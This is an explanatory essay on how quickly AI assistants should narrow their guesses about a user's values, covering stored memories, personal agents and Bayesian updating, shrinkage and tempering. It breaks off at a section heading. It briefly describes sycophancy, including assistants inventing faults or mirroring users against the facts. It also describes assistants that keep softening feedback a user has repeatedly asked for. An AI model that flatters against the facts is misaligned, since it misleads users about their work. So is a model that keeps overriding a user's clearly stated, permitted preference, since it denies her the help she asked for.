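# How quickly should an AI assistant settle on what one user values?

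## What is an assistant's guess about a user's values, and what does it mean for it to collapse?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are programs that use a large language model to answer requests in ordinary language. Different users can need different answers to the same request, so developers have given their assistants ways to adapt to each user, mostly by keeping notes on past conversations and feeding them back in later. This is usually called personalisation, and it requires a working guess about what the user values, for which the evidence tends to be thin and ambiguous. Statisticians and designers of recommender systems (the software that picks videos, products or news for each visitor) have long worried about how quickly such a guess should narrow. The question has become pressing for assistants because they now keep notes on users for years and, since the autumn of 2026, spend users'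 money.

Suppose a woman who wants to start a business pastes her plan into an assistant she has never used before and writes "be brutally honest". Her request is consistent with three different preferences. She may like blunt criticism in general. She may want it only today, because she meets the bank tomorrow and would rather hear any bad news first. Or she may want it only for this plan, because her savings depend on it, and would dislike the same tone on any other subject.

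Each reading is a *value hypothesis*, meaning a working guess, explicit or implicit, about what a particular user values. Her message is a *signal*, which is anything a user says, chooses or does that the assistant can treat as evidence of what she values. Asking a follow-up question and closing the window are signals too. *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, by Tolety, Mika and colleagues, separates signals that users give explicitly, through settings, thumbs up or down and direct instructions, from those that a model infers from repeated interaction. The founder's message is about as explicit as a signal can be, but it still leaves open how far her wish extends.

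Probability theory has three terms for describing how the assistant should update its guess. The *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives the hypotheses before seeing this user's signals, usually based on other users. If most people who ask for brutal honesty about one document want ordinary tact about the next, the prior gives more probability to the narrow readings. The *likelihood* is how probable a signal would be if a given hypothesis were true. The *posterior* is the set of probabilities after taking the signals into account, calculated using Bayes' rule.

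A person who wanted gentle encouragement would rarely write "be brutally honest", so the message is strong evidence against that hypothesis. But someone who always likes bluntness, someone with a bank meeting in the morning and someone anxious about this one plan would all write it, the first perhaps a little more readily. The message therefore barely distinguishes those three, and the posterior among them stays close to the prior. If an assistant becomes confident that she values bluntness in general, that confidence came from something other than her message.

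As signals accumulate, probability tends to gather on one hypothesis or a few similar ones. This *concentration* is fine. If she makes the same request about a cover letter, a speech and the colour of her kitchen, the general reading deserves most of the probability. *Collapse* is concentration so complete that the assistant acts as if no other hypothesis were possible. For example, she shares her first poem with no instructions, and the assistant criticizes it harshly. She writes "ouch", and the assistant takes this as a sign that the criticism is working, whereas a merely confident assistant would have taken it as a reason to reconsider.

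The readings also differ in how long they would stay true. A *momentary preference* is what a user wants at the time of the signal, which may not last, while a *considered preference* is what she would endorse on reflection and over time. The user's wish for harshness tonight could be either.

### Where the guess resides

Hardly any assistant in public use keeps a list of hypotheses with a probability for each. Some research systems come closer, and Tolety and colleagues describe methods that infer a hidden vector of preferences for each user. For ordinary assistants, though, "posterior" describes behaviour. We could test that behaviour by giving the assistant a hundred varied requests from the founder over the following months, counting how many it answers bluntly, and then checking how much she must object before it becomes tactful again. An assistant that is blunt on nearly all of them,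 and stays blunt after she objects, behaves like a reasoner with a collapsed posterior, whatever its internal workings.

The behaviour has several sources, and the most immediate is the conversation itself. A language model takes the whole exchange as its input, so "be brutally honest" affects every later answer in the same chat. This is *in-context updating*, in which a model revises its answers based on information supplied during the conversation. The effect ends with the conversation unless some other process saves the information elsewhere.

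That other process usually writes to a *user profile*, a stored summary of facts and inferred preferences that the model receives along with the user's request. The profile is part of the prompt, so a line such as "prefers brutally honest feedback" affects later requests much as if the founder had typed it each time, and a single signal gets the force of a standing instruction. With retrieved memories, the system instead searches a store of past material for passages relevant to the present request and adds only those, which can preserve more of the original context.

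The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, come last. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Tolety and colleagues point out that this teaches the model aggregate preferences and misses what is particular to one person. Developers could train a separate model on each user's own texts, but Tolety and colleagues consider this hardly feasible at scale. So the weights mostly reflect what users in general seem to like, which makes them the closest thing an assistant has to a prior.

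The middle layer has grown quickly, for example in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that the first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that compiles memories from many past conversations without any request. A new version built on that process began to reach users on 4 June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). Users can read a summary of the compiled memories, correct it, and tell ChatGPT which topics to raise.

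The new version also revises memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes, after the trip, a record that the user went. This is a real improvement for facts with an end date, but "be brutally honest" doesn't have one. To retire the founder's request at the right time, the system would have to guess how long she meant it to last, because she didn't say.

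Profiles can now also move between companies. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool that Google launched in March 2026 to import memories from other assistants into its own, Gemini. Gaertner complains that such a log holds "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". The founder's second assistant could start with the conclusion that she likes harsh feedback, but without the business plan that prompted it.

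### Belief, reply and storage

An assistant can respond quickly or slowly to a signal about a user's values in at least three separate ways. Its belief can shift a lot or a little, its current reply can follow the signal closely or loosely, and the system may or may not record something for later.

In the founder's case, the assistant can decide separately what to reply, what to believe and what to store. Blunt criticism of the plan suits all three readings of her message, so the assistant can give it at once without settling which reading is true. Its belief about her general tastes should hardly change. An accurate note would be "Asked for blunt criticism of her business plan on 5 December", whereas storing "Prefers brutal honesty" would be a collapse, even if the reply that evening was exactly what she wanted. The assistant could also be too slow and too fast in the same exchange, if it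 hedges and flatters tonight while a background process stores "Prefers brutal honesty" for use next month.

The best public evidence on what an assistant writes down about its users comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT histories donated by 80 regular users. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the users. The user's message contained a recognisable command, such as "remember" or "note that", in only 4% of cases, and ChatGPT initiated the other 96% itself. A search for trigger words will miss some oddly phrased requests, but it would have to miss a great many to change the finding that ChatGPT initiated most entries. About half of the entries (52%) held psychological information, and 73% of those recorded desires, which include preferences, wishes and goals. Guesses about what users want therefore made up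 nearly two in five of all entries.

In one example from the study, a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and the stored memory was "User likes Nirvana". The user may well like Nirvana, but someone making a playlist for a brother could have written the same thing. A list of similar bands would be the right reply in either case, but the memory could be wrong if the playlist was for the brother.

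Dash and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rate each entry against the user's full history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. These ratings are fairly reassuring about outright invention, but less so about scope. A rater could give "User prefers brutally honest feedback" a high mark as a passable paraphrase of what the founder wrote, even though it omits "on this plan, tonight". The entries also predate the June 2026 system, and the published accounts of that system cited above include no comparable outside audit.

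### How many people this concerns

OpenAI describes applying memory to "hundreds of millions of users" of ChatGPT. Until 2026, the dreaming system served only paying subscribers. The company says it has since cut the computing needed to serve free users about fivefold, enough to start offering it to them too.

Personal agents are newer and fewer, but their guesses about a user's values matter more because they carry out tasks as well as answer questions. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Depending on the access a user grants, they browse the web, send emails and make purchases. OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they "learn what matters to you" and will offer help without being asked.

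Meta describes its rival agent in similar terms. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says the agent learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to each person. A month before the launch, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, promised everyone an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about", in an essay quoted by Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. Muse became available on 8 September. Zuckerberg told analysts that by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up and a quarter of them used it daily, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Setting up an agent is a weak measure of use, but the number of weekly users was also large for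 such a new product. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on internal company data from the weeks after launch, reports that a little over 3 million people gave it at least one prompt a week.

With an agent, the "reply" may be an order or email it has already sent. If the founder's agent has wrongly concluded that she values bluntness and sends her business partner a blunt email, she learns of the mistake from the partner.

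### Two errors and their relatives

An assistant adapts too little when it stays closer to its prior than the signals justify, as when the founder asks for brutal honesty and gets a page of encouragement with two mild suggestions at the end. It adapts too much when it moves further from its prior than the signals justify, as with the poem. Four other terms name more specific errors, most of which are kinds or consequences of adapting too much.

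*Sycophancy* is agreeing with, praising or mirroring a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or independence. As well as the more familiar flattery, it includes inventing faults in a sound plan because the founder asked for harshness. Tolety and colleagues limit personalisation to the style of the response when a question has a verifiable answer. The founder's preferences can thus shape how the assistant tells her that her cash-flow forecast doesn't add up, but not its judgement of whether the forecast adds up.

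A *filter bubble* is a narrowed range of content or options that results from a system selecting what one user sees. For example, an assistant that has concluded a user prefers hard truths tells her only why businesses like hers fail. An *echo chamber* is the strengthening of a user's interest or view through repeated exposure to the same kind of content. After some months of those answers, she believes her business is hopeless. *Lock-in* is a state in which a system keeps serving an early preference and so makes it harder for the user to change. She might now welcome some encouragement, but the assistant never offers any, so she never gets the chance to respond well to it.

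Researchers use the older terms "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" loosely. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) trace "echo chamber" in its internet sense to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in 2001 and "filter bubble" to the activist Eli Pariser in 2011, then list five competing definitions of "filter bubble". They consider the evidence for both phenomena mixed, partly because studies that define them differently can't be compared. They also insist on distinguishing what a system shows people, what people engage with and what people think. Finding that a system shows people a narrower selection therefore doesn't establish that their views have changed.

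## How fast should a few signals move the guess?

To tell whether an assistant adapts too much or too little, we need to know how far the signals should move its guess. For a case as simple as the founder's, Bayes' rule gives an exact answer once we specify how common a taste for blunt criticism is, and how often people with and without that taste ask for such criticism. The numbers here are invented, but most of the conclusions hold even with fairly large changes to them.

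Suppose 30% of users like blunt criticism in general, and ask for it 60% of the time when they share work. The other 70% ask for it 20% of the time, because they have a bank meeting in the morning or a plan matters more to them than usual. Of a hundred users who share a business plan, 18 will ask for bluntness and like it in general (60% of 30), and 14 will ask for it without liking it in general (20% of 70). The founder is one of these 32, so the probability that she likes bluntness in general is 18 in 32, or 56%.

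The calculation is easier to repeat with odds, meaning the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. In that form Bayes' rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, here 0.6/0.2 = 3. The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. One request for bluntness multiplies them by 3 to give 1.29, which is 56% again. A second request on a separate occasion raises the odds to 3.86 (79%), and a third raises them to 11.6 (92%).

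The assistant should also update when a user doesn't ask for bluntness. People who like bluntness share work without asking for it to be blunt 40% of the time, and other people do so 80% of the time, so each time this happens, the odds that the user likes bluntness halve. If the founder had pasted in her plan without comment, the guess should have dropped from 30% to 18%. An assistant that learns only from requests will end up blunt with nearly everyone, because even people who prefer tact sometimes ask for bluntness.

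The prior matters a lot after one signal but hardly at all after twenty. If only 10% of users liked bluntness, one request would raise the guess to 25% and three would raise it to 75%. An assistant that starts from 10% instead of 30% therefore needs a little more than one extra signal to reach the same guess.

### The average speed

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Each occasion adds ln 3 = 1.10 to the logarithm of the odds if the founder asks for bluntness and subtracts 0.69 if she doesn't. If she really does like bluntness she asks 60% of the time, so the average gain per occasion is:

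0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.38

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) of the false hypothesis from the true one, measured in nats. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, relate it to the quality of predictions. For each event, a hypothesis receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The KL divergence is the average extra penalty per event for predicting with the false hypothesis instead of the true one. Hypotheses that predict nearly the same behaviour have a divergence near zero, so no method can tell them apart quickly.

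At an average of 0.38 nats per occasion, it takes about eight occasions to raise the odds twentyfold (ln 20 = 3.0), which would bring the founder from 30% to 90%. But about one in six people who do like bluntness will, by chance, ask for it three times or fewer in eight occasions, leaving the odds lower than at the start.

The speed also depends heavily on how informative the signals are. If people who like bluntness asked for it on 45% of occasions and everyone else on 35%, the divergence would be 0.021 nats and the same twentyfold shift would take about 140 occasions. Much of what people type and click is probably closer to this weak evidence. Designing an assistant to settle sooner would not make its conclusion any better supported.

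### Three signals or one?

The 92% figure comes from tripling the odds three times, which is correct only if each request is independent evidence. Suppose instead that the founder asks for bluntness about her plan, a cover letter and a speech in one evening, and that her mood that evening determines all three requests. The probability of all three requests is then the same as the probability of one, 0.6 if she likes bluntness in general and 0.2 if she doesn't. The likelihood ratio is still 3, so the probability that she likes bluntness in general should stay at 56%.

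An assistant usually can't tell whether a mood is affecting a user's requests, but it can allow for the possibility. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one mood determines all of tonight's requests, whether or not she likes bluntness, and a 90% chance that the requests are independent. The probability of three requests is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.216 = 0.254 if she likes bluntness and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.027 if she doesn't. The ratio is 9.4 instead of 27, and the posterior is 80% instead of 92%. The posterior falls this much because a user who dislikes bluntness would almost never ask for it three times by coincidence (0.008), so if such a user does ask three times, a mood is a much more likely explanation. Even a 1.3% chance of a mood is enough to lower the posterior to about 90%.

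Signals are usually only partly dependent on each other. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard result for normally distributed errors: n signals whose errors have correlation ρ carry as much information as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three signals are equivalent to one and a half independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two.

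The values differ slightly for yes-or-no reports. Shao and colleagues built artificial cases in which two sources each gave three reports about a hidden fact, and each report was right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3.0 independent reports when their errors were unrelated, 1.7 when the errors had a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6, and 1.0 when the reports were copies. If we apply those weights to the founder, her 92% falls to roughly 74% at a correlation of 0.3, 63% at 0.6, and 56% for copies.

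Counting each evening once, whatever happens in it, is right when its signals only repeat each other. Otherwise it throws away evidence, so it can't replace an estimate of how strongly the signals depend on each other. Shao and colleagues tested the equivalent instruction, telling language models to count each source once, on 2,976 cases with a known right answer. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly and ended up further from the correct posterior than without it. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when reports were independent, but did better with it when they were copies.

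People also repeat themselves when mood isn't the cause. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a six-round game in which one player had hidden preferences and the other had to book flights for them. Players kept mentioning the same few salient features, so their later remarks added less information than the number of remarks would suggest.

The same game also shows how to handle a remark of uncertain scope. When a player says "i like the cheap jetblue flight", JetBlue may be a lasting favourite or just a way to identify one flight on the screen. To account for both, Lin and colleagues averaged the probability that the player would say this to get the right flight now and the probability that the player would say it to describe a general taste. Their program used this average as the likelihood when it updated a posterior over the player's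 preferences after each remark. Given new sets of three flights, it picked the best one 59.1% of the time, against 52.8% for a version that treated remarks purely as instructions and 57.8% for one that treated them purely as descriptions of taste. Choosing the better of those two narrower versions with hindsight, round by round, would have given 62.9%, so uncertainty about scope still reduced accuracy.

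### How much weight should other users get?

People like bluntness to different degrees, so the assistant has to estimate how much the founder likes it, not just whether he or she does, as in the example so far. A simple model places each user's taste on a scale from 0 (wants only encouragement) to 10 (wants no cushioning). Users' true tastes vary around a population average with variance τ², and each signal equals the user's true taste plus noise with variance σ². The average of n independent signals then has variance σ²/n around that user's true taste.

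The best estimate weights each piece of information by the inverse of its variance. The user's own data therefore get the weight

(n/σ²) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²) = n/(n + k), where k = σ²/τ²

and the population average gets the rest. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the estimate for each user towards the average. For bell-shaped distributions it is exactly what Bayes' rule prescribes, and for other shapes it is still the best estimate that uses a simple weighted average. Insurers have long used the same weight to price policies for customers with few past claims.

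The constant k is the noise variance divided by the between-user variance. After k signals, the user's own data and the population average count equally. With k = 4, the user's data gets a weight of 0.2 after one signal, 0.5 after four and 0.8 after sixteen. If the population average is 4 and the founder's requests all indicate a 9, the estimate should be 5 after one request, 6.5 after four and 8 after sixteen.

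A weight of 0.2 gives a lower average squared error than either taking her request at face value or ignoring it, though it may seem low for such an emphatic request. When k = 4, taking the first signal at face value gives an error of 4τ², four times the τ² from ignoring it and treating everyone as average. A weight of 0.2 gives 0.8τ², which is only modestly better than ignoring her.

Shrinkage minimises the average error over all users, but users whose tastes are far from the average would be better served if the assistant took their signals at face value. With k = 4 and a single signal, this applies to users more than about 2.4 standard deviations from the average, or about 1.4% of users if tastes follow a bell curve.

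How fast the guess should move depends largely on k, which varies with the subject. If a user says she is allergic to nuts, there is almost no noise and k is close to zero, so one signal deserves nearly all the weight. Signals about how gloomy she likes her business forecasts are noisier, so k is larger and each signal deserves less weight. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which fits models of individual preferences, found that the best strength for the prior differed more between moral dilemmas and films than the other setting it tuned. A single adaptation speed will therefore be too fast for some subjects and too slow for others, even with the same user.

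Correlated errors also limit the weight. If the errors in the founder's signals have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, any number of those signals provides at most as much information as two independent ones. With k = 4, the weight on her own data therefore can't exceed one third, and the assistant has to see her in other moods to learn more.

### When the preference itself changes

If the user has one fixed taste, as shrinkage assumes, the nth signal should move the estimate by 1/(n + k) of the gap between the signal and the current guess. With k = 4, the first signal closes a fifth of the gap and the hundredth closes less than one per cent. This is sensible if her taste never changes, since after a hundred signals the assistant has already learned most of what there is to know about it.

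If she does change, the assistant is very slow to adjust. In the earlier example with two hypotheses, suppose she has liked bluntness for fifty occasions, so that the odds are on average about 84 million to one in favor of bluntness. She then comes to prefer tact and asks for bluntness on only 20% of occasions. The log-odds now fall by 0.33 per occasion, so the assistant needs about 55 more occasions before it regards the two hypotheses as equally likely. If the posterior has reached exactly 100%, no evidence can change it, because Bayes' rule updates the other hypothesis's probability by multiplying it, and that probability is zero.

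The assistant can fix this by including in its model the possibility that her taste changes. If it allows a 2% chance before each occasion that her taste has flipped, the probability that she prefers bluntness can't start any occasion above 98%. About five occasions in a row without a request for bluntness then bring that probability below 50%. Without the 2% allowance, it would take 27 such occasions in a row to bring it below 50% from odds of 84 million to one.

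For tastes on a scale, the corresponding tool is the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy observations. Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, give the version needed here, in which the true value takes a small random step between observations. Let q be the variance of that step divided by the noise variance, and measure all uncertainty in units of the noise variance. If the uncertainty before a signal is P, the signal should close a fraction K = P/(P + 1) of the gap. This fraction is the *gain*. After the signal the uncertainty drops to K, and before the next one drift adds q. In the long run the two effects balance, so P = K + q. Substituting this into the formula for K gives K² + qK − q = 0, and therefore:

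K = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

The gain, K, settles at 0.18 if drift variance is 0.04 times noise variance, and at 0.62 if the two are equal. Each new signal reduces the remaining weight of older ones by a fraction K. At a gain of 0.18, a signal loses half its weight after three or four newer ones, and at 0.62 it loses more than half after just one.

A drift of 0.04 per signal seems too fast for most tastes, though not for moods. With k = 4, the between-user variance is 0.25 of the noise variance, so the difference between two randomly chosen users has a variance of 0.5. At a drift of 0.04, a user would differ that much from her earlier self after about twelve signals. With a drift of 0.001, the gain settles at 0.03 and the half-life is about 22 signals.

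The gain should depend on elapsed time as well as the number of signals. Suppose it has settled at 0.18 and the founder then sends no signals for fifty periods while her tastes keep drifting. Her first signal on return should get a gain of 0.69, because the assistant has become less certain of its guess. Letting uncertainty grow during silence would handle tastes roughly as OpenAI's memory system already handles facts with an end date, but the assistant wouldn't have to guess when a taste expires.

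The filter thus needs two settings, each measured relative to the noise. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, which fits the filter to human learners, makes clear that the initial uncertainty determines how fast learning starts and the drift determines how fast it continues.

Estimating the drift for a particular user is difficult. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, point out that drift and noise both make a person's behaviour look surprising, but more drift should speed learning up and more noise should slow it down. An assistant can tell them apart by the order of the signals, because drift makes neighbouring signals resemble each other and noise doesn't. If the founder asks for bluntness three times and then for tact three times, she has probably changed. If she alternates, she is probably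 just variable, and the assistant should settle somewhere in the middle. But six signals are few for such a judgement, and a learner that underestimates the noise will also mistake it for drift. Both errors make it learn too fast.

### What a wrong likelihood does

All these calculations assume that the likelihoods are right, that is, that people who dislike bluntness ask for it on 20% of occasions. Suppose the founder generally dislikes bluntness but has a difficult year, facing a lender or an investor most weeks, and asks for it on 45% of occasions. Neither hypothesis fits that rate. Each occasion now adds an average of 0.45 × 1.10 − 0.55 × 0.69 = 0.11 to the log-odds that she has a general taste for bluntness. After a hundred occasions, the odds typically favour this false hypothesis by around 35,000 to one.

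More data makes this worse, because with each occasion the log-odds between two hypotheses grow, on average, by the difference between their KL divergences from the user's actual behaviour. The posterior therefore moves towards whichever hypothesis predicts her behaviour better, even if it is quite wrong about her values. In the example, the dividing line is asking for bluntness 38.7% of the time. Given enough occasions, a user who asks 38% of the time ends up almost certainly classed as disliking bluntness and one who asks 40% of the time as liking it, although the two behave almost identically.

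Berk (1966) studied this situation in general in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, and showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses even when none of them is true. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains that these are the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. When several are equally close, the posterior may never settle, as Berk's example shows. If a user asked for bluntness on exactly 38.7% of occasions, the log-odds would follow a random walk. After a hundred occasions, the odds would be more than 300 to one in one direction or the other for about half of such users, and the direction would be due to chance alone.

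Later theorems extend these results but require stricter conditions than most users would meet. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, gives conditions for convergence when all hypotheses are wrong and the data depend on each other, as is realistic for a person with moods. Grünwald and van Ommen warn that beliefs can fail to converge even to the least wrong hypothesis in rather simple problems.

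A learner often gets the likelihoods wrong because it is mistaken about what else the person could have done. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper effectively can't judge a cheaper package on its merits, and a robot that overlooks this concludes that she values flashy packaging. In extreme cases, the learner updates strongly towards the opposite of the person's real preference. An assistant could make this kind of mistake if it offered the founder only "encouraging" and "brutal". If she wanted candour without cruelty, she may have picked "brutal" as the nearest option, and an assistant that treated this as a free choice among all tones would overestimate her taste for harshness.

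Wrong assumptions about how people choose do similar damage. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who can see only a few steps ahead, so she walks to a nearby reward and misses a more distant one. A learner that assumes she can see the whole map concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more to her. Across the simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

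We only partly know how sensitive inference is to small errors of this sort. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a model of human behaviour can be almost right and still produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred preferences. But their proof uses an adversarial case, in which the person's behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the learner observes. They also proved that if raising the value of an option never makes a person less inclined to choose it (their formal condition is somewhat stronger), the expected squared error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the KL divergence between the assumed behaviour and the real one. Experiments in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including one with demonstrations by real people, agreed with this more hopeful result. Better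 models of users should therefore improve an assistant's guesses, but the bound on the error also grows as behaviour becomes less informative about preferences, and a few casual remarks are not very informative.

### Turning down the evidence

If the likelihood may be wrong in some unknown way, one response is to trust it less. A *tempered* posterior uses the likelihood raised to a power η between 0 and 1:

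posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes, and at η = 0 the posterior equals the prior. At η = 0.5, the founder's three requests for bluntness count as one and a half. They multiply the odds by √27 ≈ 5.2 instead of 27, which gives a probability of 69% instead of 92%.

| Requests for bluntness | Independent | All from one mood | Tempered, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 43% |
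| 2 | 79% | 56% | 56% |
| 3 | 92% | 56% | 69% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 56% | 92% |

Grünwald and van Ommen argued for tempering with a small experiment. They generated data with about half the points scattered around a flat line and the rest at a single spot exactly on it. Their model wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere. Given 100 points, ordinary Bayes fitted an elaborate curve and predicted poorly. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by checking how well the model predicts each new point from the earlier ones. It chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted very well. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did almost as well as ordinary Bayes, and sometimes better. They left open how often real data cause this kind of failure.

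When the model is correct, tempering with η fixed at 0.5 halves the average speed of learning. The founder who really does like bluntness has to ask six times instead of three before the posterior passes 90%. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, note that ordinary Bayes makes optimal use of the data when the model is right, so any tempering then wastes information.

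The main result McLatchie and colleagues prove is that the choice of η makes almost no difference to predictions in larger samples. The founder's difficult year also shows the limits of tempering. With η = 0.5, her 45% of requests still push the log-odds the wrong way, but at half the speed, so the assistant reaches the same false certainty after about twice as many occasions. McLatchie and colleagues also observe that tempering doesn't by itself repair predictions that are badly calibrated because the model is wrong. Tempering helps mostly in small samples, which is what an assistant has while it is getting to know a user.

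Choosing η is harder than using it. In one application in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024), a model of words and their contexts performed best at η = 0.6, and its performance broke down at 0.3. One suggestion is to choose η by comparing the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check can't distinguish one value of η from another in a basic Gaussian model.

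The table also shows that tempering is a crude remedy. It gives too little weight to the founder's first request, when repetition isn't yet a problem, and still gives too much to her sixth if all six came from one evening. Tempering is meant for errors nobody has identified, so when the designer knows what is wrong with the likelihood, it is better to correct it, for example by adding the possibility that the requests reflect a passing mood.

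### How sure is sure enough?

In the Bayesian account, an assistant with a posterior of 56% still has to choose an action, which is a separate step. It averages how well each possible action would turn out under every hypothesis, weighted by the hypotheses' probabilities, and takes the action with the best average. Language models don't necessarily keep the two steps separate. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that models recommending flights were more decisive in their choices than an exact Bayesian assistant.

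For a choice between committing to a value hypothesis and holding off, the averaging reduces to a threshold. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true. Committing wrongly has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, where C is the cost of a wrong commitment, and holding off has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of a missed adaptation. Committing is better when:

p > C / (C + M)

For the tone of tonight's reply, the two possible mistakes are about equally bad, because either way the founder reads one unsuitable answer and says so. The threshold is therefore 50%, and 56% exceeds it, even without counting her explicit request for bluntness tonight.

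A lasting record needs a high threshold. If the assistant fails to store "Prefers brutal honesty", the user has to type one more sentence next time. If it stores the line wrongly, she may get nine harsh answers before she works out why and deletes it. If each harsh answer is as bad as typing the extra sentence, a wrong entry is nine times as bad as a missing one, so the assistant should be sure to at least 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, before storing it. One request falls far short of that, and three from the same evening also fall short. Three independent requests just pass, at 92%.

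Storing the line by mistake after those three requests does much more harm than waiting by mistake. If the harm from a missed adaptation counts as one unit, an assistant that waits when the requests were independent loses about 0.2 units on average compared with storing the line. It loses about 3.4 units if it stores the line and the requests came from one mood. Waiting for another day is therefore better unless the designer is very confident that the requests were independent. The assistant could also ask her, which takes a moment of her attention.

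Higher stakes require more confidence, but reaching it can take only a little more evidence. Suppose the founder's agent is deciding whether to send blunt emails in her name, and a wrongly blunt email would do 99 times as much harm as a needlessly polite one. The agent should then be 99% sure that she likes bluntness. Five requests for bluntness on separate occasions would be enough, but fifty in one evening would leave it only 56% sure.

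## What is lost when an assistant adapts too slowly?

The 90% threshold for storing "Prefers brutal honesty" was based on the founder having to type only one extra sentence if the assistant failed to adapt. That is right if the assistant soon gets another chance to adapt and takes it. If it never learns, she has to type the sentence every time she shares work. If she does so twenty times, those twenty sentences are weighed against nine harsh answers from a wrong entry, and the threshold falls to 9/(9 + 20), or 31%. The assistant was 56% sure after her first request, which would then be enough to store the line. Waiting does little harm only if the assistant learns in the meantime, and many language models learn surprisingly little from a user's choices.

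### The case for speed

On many subjects, nobody knows better than the user what she wants. If the founder asks for the verdict before the reasons, or for shorter paragraphs, her first request deserves nearly all the weight, just as it would if she mentioned a nut allergy. An assistant that needs to hear it three times is ignoring good evidence. She doesn't have the same authority on questions of fact, such as whether her cash-flow forecast adds up.

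Few users will keep repeating themselves anyway. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *PersonaMem-v2* that most people treat chatbots as tools and reveal their preferences only in passing, for example in an email they want polished. An assistant that waits for a clear instruction will often never get one. The founder may just delete the caveats from every draft without ever asking for fewer, and a slow assistant will keep adding them.

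An assistant can also be slow to adapt because its developer has made a judgement about what is good for the user. Suppose she has asked for bluntness on five separate days, and the assistant still softens its criticism because its developer thinks harsh feedback discourages people. Uncertainty about what she wants no longer explains the delay; the developer has overruled her. That may be right in some cases, such as when a user in distress asks for cruelty, but the developer should then defend it as protection, not as caution about the evidence. The default tone is mostly the one preferred by the people who rated answers during training, so an assistant that is slow to leave it puts their preferences ahead of hers.

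The argument applies to more than tone. If an agent negotiates the founder's lease, she presumably wants it to consider how much she hates moving. Career advice is worse if it ignores how she gets on with her boss, which a good human adviser would take into account. Some critics' objection that people shouldn't always get what they prefer applies just as much to choices people make without an AI. Others object that the system treats people differently according to what it infers about them, but personal advice is usually meant to do that. On this view, tailoring in the user's interest is mostly good, and the danger is tailoring that serves someone else, for example by keeping her chatting or spending. If that happens, she can reset the profile or leave.

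This argument is convincing for a system that pursues its user's preferences and has them roughly right. But commercial pressure may stop a system from pursuing them at all. Even a well-meant system can get them wrong, and a reset helps only if the user notices the mistake. Inaccuracy alone doesn't justify adapting slowly, though. Slowing an assistant down helps when it reads too much into a few signals, and several experiments have found models that read too little into them.

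### Five rounds of flights

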